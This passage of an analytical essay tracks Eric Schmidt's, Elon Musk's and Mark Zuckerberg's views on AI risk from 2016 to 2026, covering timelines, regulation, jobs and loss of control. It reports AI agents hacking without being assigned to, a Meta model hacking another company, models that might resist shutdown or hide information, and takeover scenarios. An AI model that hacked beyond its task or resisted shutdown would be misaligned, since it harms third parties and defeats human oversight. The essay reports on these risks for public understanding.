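Schmidt, Zuckerberg and Bezos had all led companies that stood to profit from AI, and the press pointed this out. AFP's *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017) noted that Facebook was one of Silicon Valley's largest investors in the technology. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Downplays Elon Musk's Worries About AI* (2017) noted that Nadella's company was also investing heavily in it.

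Schmidt's concern about misuse was reasonable. When he spoke in Paris about policing it, Google's own employees had already been doing some of that work. More than 4,000 of them had signed a petition against the company's $9 million contract to provide AI to the Pentagon. About a week after he spoke, Google's executives announced that they would not renew the contract.

But a motive doesn't refute an argument. If delaying safer cars leads to more deaths, it does so whether or not Zuckerberg makes money from AI. The objection about motives also applies to Musk. Schmidt had pointed out in Stockholm that Musk's OpenAI was promoting the kind of AI under discussion, and Vanian observed that Tesla depended on machine learning as much as Facebook did. Commercial interest also doesn't explain well who was worried. Domingos, a university professor, dismissed the danger, while Hassabis, who ran a laboratory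 owned by Google, wanted to prepare for it.

The published account includes no supporting reason for Schmidt's claim that humans would always remain in charge, so listeners could rely only on his judgement. That gave them more reason to ask whether his position had affected it.

### Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026

Zuckerberg later came to expect superintelligence soon. His company, by then renamed Meta, began hiring leading researchers to build it, and in July 2025 he wrote that it was "now in sight", VentureBeat reported. He set out his views at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026.

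Much of it resembled his broadcast nine years earlier. He was surprised that so many AI developers were "filled with doom", and said he didn't understand why people who expected AI to make humans irrelevant would rush to build it. He predicted better health, more invention and, over time, more employment. He still opposed slowing down, but now gave more reasons. He warned that delaying American models "even by a month" could help foreign competitors, and said that the long-term answer to risks from scientific discovery was faster science.

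His view of the danger had changed much more since 2017, when he called doomsday scenarios irresponsible. He now expected people to be using superintelligence within a few years, and he wrote in a section on existential risk that AI might gain enough power to put "humanity in peril". He explained that this could happen through recursive self-improvement. An AI that worked on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. It could then become more powerful than everyone else combined, even with a small share of the world's computers.

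His solution is to give superintelligent agents to billions of people, so that no single system or institution can dominate. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Companies would use most of their computing power for people's own goals and a smaller part for self-improvement. They would also give the government early access to unfinished models so it could protect critical systems. At Meta, independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models, because he doesn't think he or anyone else should decide alone.

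This is a serious answer to Musk's 2018 warning about a dictator, since taking over the world is harder when rivals have the same tools. It works less well where attack is easier than defence. On biological weapons, Zuckerberg says that few precedents exist and that society should adjust if harmful examples begin to appear. Musk's objection to waiting for harm applies here too, because the first example might be very large.

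The plan is weaker still against loss of control. Many superintelligent systems could keep one another in check without people having power over any of them. Zuckerberg replies that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use them, companies must have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its users want. But people often trust products that later prove unsafe, and an agent that serves its user well today may become harder to control as it grows more capable. Zuckerberg himself says that a self-improving AI is "by definition" advancing its own goals, and that any laboratory that refuses to build one will fall behind. Musk made a similar argument about competition to the governors.

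The essay also recommends what Meta sells. It appeared at an awkward time, days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement. He found it equally hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, as Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Wang defended Meta's safety work and praised Zuckerberg's proposal to limit the computing power spent on self-improvement. But he rejected the idea that superintelligence was inevitable and urged the industry to leave its "default path".

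## Where they disagreed, and the evidence since

Wang wrote his warning eight and a half years after the Paris interview. By then there was evidence on much of what Schmidt and Musk had disagreed about: how soon very capable AI would arrive, whether people would misuse it or lose control of it, when governments should step in, and what would happen to jobs. Schmidt had also moved much closer to Musk's view on loss of control, though he still opposed slowing AI down.

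### Timing

In Munich in 2018, Schmidt placed "movie-inspired death scenarios" one to two decades away, which means between 2028 and 2038. Musk claimed that AI was improving faster than experts expected. The period Schmidt gave hasn't begun, so it's too early to judge his forecast, but AI has moved a long way towards the kind of system those scenarios require.

The best models are no longer narrow AI. In November 2026, Levent Alpoge of the AI company Anthropic announced that he had guided its general-purpose model, Claude, through a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Giella reported. The hypothesis is widely considered the hardest open problem in mathematics. Sholto Douglas, a technical lead at Anthropic, said that 18 months earlier he had been writing code line by line, and that models could now do one or two days of work on their own, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停*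 (2026).

AI has also begun to speed up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's rate of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, mostly because of its own use of AI. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) calls this a crude form of recursive self-improvement, but adds that Anthropic kept many data points out of the report and was about to sell shares to the public. People still direct the research, and a doubled rate of progress is far short of an intelligence explosion.

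Forecasters disagree about what happens next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said "the better part of a decade". In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Not everyone has shortened their forecasts, and Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, set out a sceptic's view of self-improvement.

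Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together two of the positions. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it more likely than not that AI will outperform every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the probability at about 20 per cent, and his median date for the full automation of work is 2040. They differ mainly over whether AI systems doing AI research could keep improving AI without more computers or new data. If they could, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies will probably lose control of their systems within a couple of years unless they slow down substantially.

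Schmidt's period falls in the middle of these forecasts, starting after Christiano's year and ending two years before Erdil's median. Schmidt's estimate has therefore held up well, and better than the view that superintelligence was a fringe concern. But if the early forecasts are right, the decade he proposed to wait was when people needed to prepare, so his advice to "worry about them in a while" has aged badly.

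Schmidt's later estimates have been less steady. In May 2024 he told Gardels, in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, that AI agents would be working together "within five years, not 10". In 2025 he said that computers "are now doing self-improvement", and that within a year AI would replace most programmers and surpass the best mathematicians, according to City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*. On one mathematics test, models' scores rose from zero to more than 60 per cent within a year, according to Huxiu.

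In March 2026, however, Schmidt said of recursive self-improvement, "It's not happening yet." He had just spent a week reviewing research on it and found only limited demonstrations (transcript in Singju Post, 2026). He also described what he called the San Francisco consensus, in which a company with a thousand AI researchers switches on an AI that can do their job, then runs a million copies, limited only by its electricity supply. He said people in San Francisco expected this within two to three years, but he didn't commit himself to that date.

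### Testing the telephone comparison

In Paris, Schmidt proposed treating AI like the telephone, inventing it first and then policing its misuse. This worked for the telephone because telephone crime does limited damage. A fraudster can cheat only so many people, and the victims survive to report it. The police can look for the culprit, and the phone company can change its systems before the next fraud. The telephone also does nothing by itself, so the harm stops when the police arrest the caller.

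Much misuse of AI is like this, including fraud and fake videos. A virus that someone designed with AI to cause an epidemic would be different, because nobody could recall it. The comparison fails completely for loss of control, because there is no culprit to arrest and, by definition, people can no longer correct or stop the system.

Schmidt's other argument was that AI's benefits are overwhelming. A small example, with invented numbers, shows why that doesn't settle whether to take precautions. Suppose AI will bring benefits worth 100 units unless it causes an irreversible catastrophe. The catastrophe has a probability of 2 per cent and would cost 1,000 units. The expected value of going ahead is

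0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 78.

That is far better than not building AI, which is worth 0. Now suppose that a longer period of safety testing would cost 5 units and halve the risk. The expected value becomes

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 − 5 = 84.

The benefits outweigh the dangers in both cases, so Schmidt could truthfully call AI a net good in either. But testing first is better by 6 units. Whether to take the precaution depends on how much risk it removes and how much benefit it gives up, and we can't work out either from knowing whether AI is good overall. The 2 per cent is also well below some real estimates. *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (Confino, 2024) reports that in October 2024 Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent.

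Schmidt could reply that precautions delay the benefits, and that the loss from delay is greater when the benefits are larger. If testing reduced the benefits by 5 per cent, it would stop being worthwhile in this example once the benefits exceeded 250 units. This is a good argument against slow or ineffective precautions, but anyone making it still has to assess each precaution separately and estimate the risk.

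Irreversible harm also rules out saving money by waiting to see what goes wrong and testing only then. This was Musk's reason for wanting early regulation.

### Schmidt's later warnings

Schmidt first came to think that misuse could be far worse than he had suggested in Paris. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, he told a Wall Street Journal conference that his concern about AI was "existential". But according to Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI poses an 'existential risk'* (2023), he defined existential risk as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", which is looser than the usual meaning of extinction or permanent ruin.

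Schmidt's examples were AI systems that discover new kinds of biology or find "zero-day exploits", software flaws that attackers can use before anyone has fixed them. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence poses ‘existential risk’ and could kill many people* quotes him as wanting to make sure such systems "are not misused by evil people". He now described a greater possible harm than he had five years earlier, when he used the phrase "evil people" about the telephone, but he still attributed the harm to people.

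A month earlier, he had hinted at another concern, saying that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, show "emergent behavior we don't understand" as they grow. By spring 2024, this had become a worry about control. In a talk at Harvard, quoted in the forum post *eric schmidt on recursive self improvement*, he said people were safe as long as a system "isn't busy learning on its own". He expected that computers would eventually talk to each other in a language humans couldn't understand, while their combined intelligence rose very rapidly.

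Schmidt told Gardels that this would be the limit, and asked whether people should then "literally unplug the computer". He said self-improving systems would bring threats that his group was not ready to discuss with China because the group didn't understand them. He also thought only AI could check what a new AI had learned, since people wouldn't know what to ask it. This was a change from Paris, where he had wanted people to police other people, and it helps only if the AI doing the checking is trustworthy. News sites, including Dnevnik.ba in *Bivši šef Google* (2026), recirculated these remarks in September 2026 as if they were new.

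In Stockholm in 2016, Schmidt dismissed a contest between people and computers over the off switch as a film plot. By December 2024, he thought people had to prepare for one. He told ABC News, "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it," and wanted somebody "with the hand on the plug". Confino reports that he also said people must make sure the AI couldn't counteract an attempt to shut it down.

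Schmidt set out a policy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens every other state, because it might dominate them or lose control of what it built. Rivals would therefore sabotage a project that seemed close to success, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They also want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

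*Superintelligence Strategy* treats loss of control as a serious risk, which Schmidt did not do in his Paris answer. But the deterrence by sabotage it proposes works only if rivals can tell how close a project is to superintelligence and act before it succeeds.

Later in 2025 Schmidt gave his bluntest warning, that computers "don't have to listen to us anymore". But in the same talk he said that scientists were in charge, with AI helping them, and called that "the right order". He probably meant by the first remark that AI could now run experiments and learn from them without step-by-step instructions, not that people had already lost control.

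In March 2026 Schmidt repeated an earlier prediction that the world might need a disaster comparable to Chernobyl, "hopefully a small one", before governments took the dangers seriously. He gave a biological or nuclear attack as an example, and stressed that he was predicting this, not recommending it. Musk had told the governors much the same about how regulation happens, but concluded that they should act before a disaster. Schmidt, by contrast, said, "I'm not suggesting slowing anything down."

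### How well developers control their models

The evidence since 2024 supports Schmidt's later warnings more than his confidence in 2018. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI might pose catastrophic or existential risks, and that models might resist being shut down or hide information, according to Huxiu. Companies list even remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely these dangers are, but it does suggest that a leading developer can't rule them out.

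There have also been real incidents. Dnevnik.ba reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described cases in which AI agents teamed up on their own initiative and carried out hacking attacks their engineers had not assigned. One of Meta's models had hacked another company that summer. The 2016 boat-racing program had also done something nobody wanted, but it could do harm only inside a video game.

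People could still stop the systems in all of these cases, so none was a full loss of control. Patel also points out that current AIs "by and large, seem to be pretty nice", and he, Kokotajlo and Erdil debated how much can be inferred from that about far more powerful ones. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence that could escape human control, so events haven't proved Musk right that one would. But they have shown that AI can do serious things its makers didn't intend, even without an evil user, so the description of the problem that Schmidt gave in Paris was incomplete.

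### Regulation and the pause

In 2018 Musk wanted a public body to study AI development and then oversee it, while Schmidt warned that rules tend to help established companies. They disagreed again after Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking AI companies to stop developing more advanced systems for six months. Schmidt told the *Australian Financial Review* that a pause "will simply benefit China". Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause* that Schmidt preferred to bring everybody together to agree on guardrails, and thought any government response would be "clumsy" because so few officials understood AI.

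Schmidt did say that the concerns about AI "could be understated", and he feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies release systems without knowing what they are doing. But voluntary rules are weakest in a race. Musk had made this argument in 2017, when he told US governors that only a regulator could make all the AI teams pause.

Schmidt's argument about China depends on the size of the American lead, which he estimated in 2024 at about two years. If the lead was similar in 2023, a six-month pause then would have used up a quarter of it, a real loss but not a decisive one. By July 2026 he thought China was only half a year behind, according to ZN.UA's *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»*. On that estimate, the same pause would now use up the whole lead. His objection has therefore become stronger, but only against a pause by one country. He had himself proposed to Gardels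 that the United States and China tell each other before training anything completely new. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that Americans should stop antagonising China if they think they will need a treaty.

Schmidt also became more willing to involve governments. "Government has a role," he told ABC in 2024, adding that technologists should not make these decisions alone. At the time, the United States had no federal AI regulation, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a broad safety bill.

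The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. By late 2026, Newsom had launched a plan for more state oversight in California, including a framework for shutting down AI agents that go rogue, according to Giella.

A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems in an emergency, Giella reports. The bill would make Schmidt's "hand on the plug" a legal requirement. Another bill would limit the development of superintelligence. Amodei has called for slower development and, according to Dnevnik.ba, Musk and Altman supported him.

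### Jobs

Schmidt said in Paris that AI was "net positive for jobs" and that ageing societies would have more jobs than people. Musk expected AI to destroy jobs but thought this was a lesser danger. Schmidt repeated his claim in 2023, at the conference where he called AI's risks existential.

By 2026 his emphasis had changed. In March he said that AI was already affecting jobs in software and some customer service, though not in every field. In July he signed *We Must Act Now*, an open letter from more than 200 economists, researchers and executives, including 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories warned that AI could transform jobs and industries within a decade and that governments must start preparing now, according to SantaBanta's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026).

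In October Schmidt told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that a company with 10,000 employees probably has "a couple of thousand people who you don't need". He mainly meant staff who coordinate others and pass information around. Fore (2026) reported in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* that a friend of Schmidt's had just laid off 20 per cent of his workforce. Schmidt said employers had to find a legal and humane way to move such people on.

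This doesn't strictly contradict what he said in Paris, since total employment can rise while some workers lose their jobs. But in 2018 he spoke of AI making workers more productive, and now he was describing workers it makes unnecessary.

Schmidt called the number a guess, and one friend's company is too little evidence to show whether the general shortage of workers he predicted will arrive.

Schmidt has a large financial interest in the outcome. Fore reports that he owns roughly 1 per cent of Anthropic, a stake that would be worth about $20 billion if the company reached its target value of $2 trillion. Anthropic sells the kind of software he expects to replace coordinators. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), he also praised the company's revenue growth in the interview with Tangen, saying it was twice as fast as Google's record.

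Schmidt's stake in Anthropic is a reason to be careful with his forecasts of what AI will do for business. It explains his warnings about control less well, since they could lead to rules that cost Anthropic money. In November 2026 he complained that the AI industry "does a terrible job of marketing our benefits" and talks only about the negatives, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*. He had by then been publicly describing some of those negatives for more than three years.
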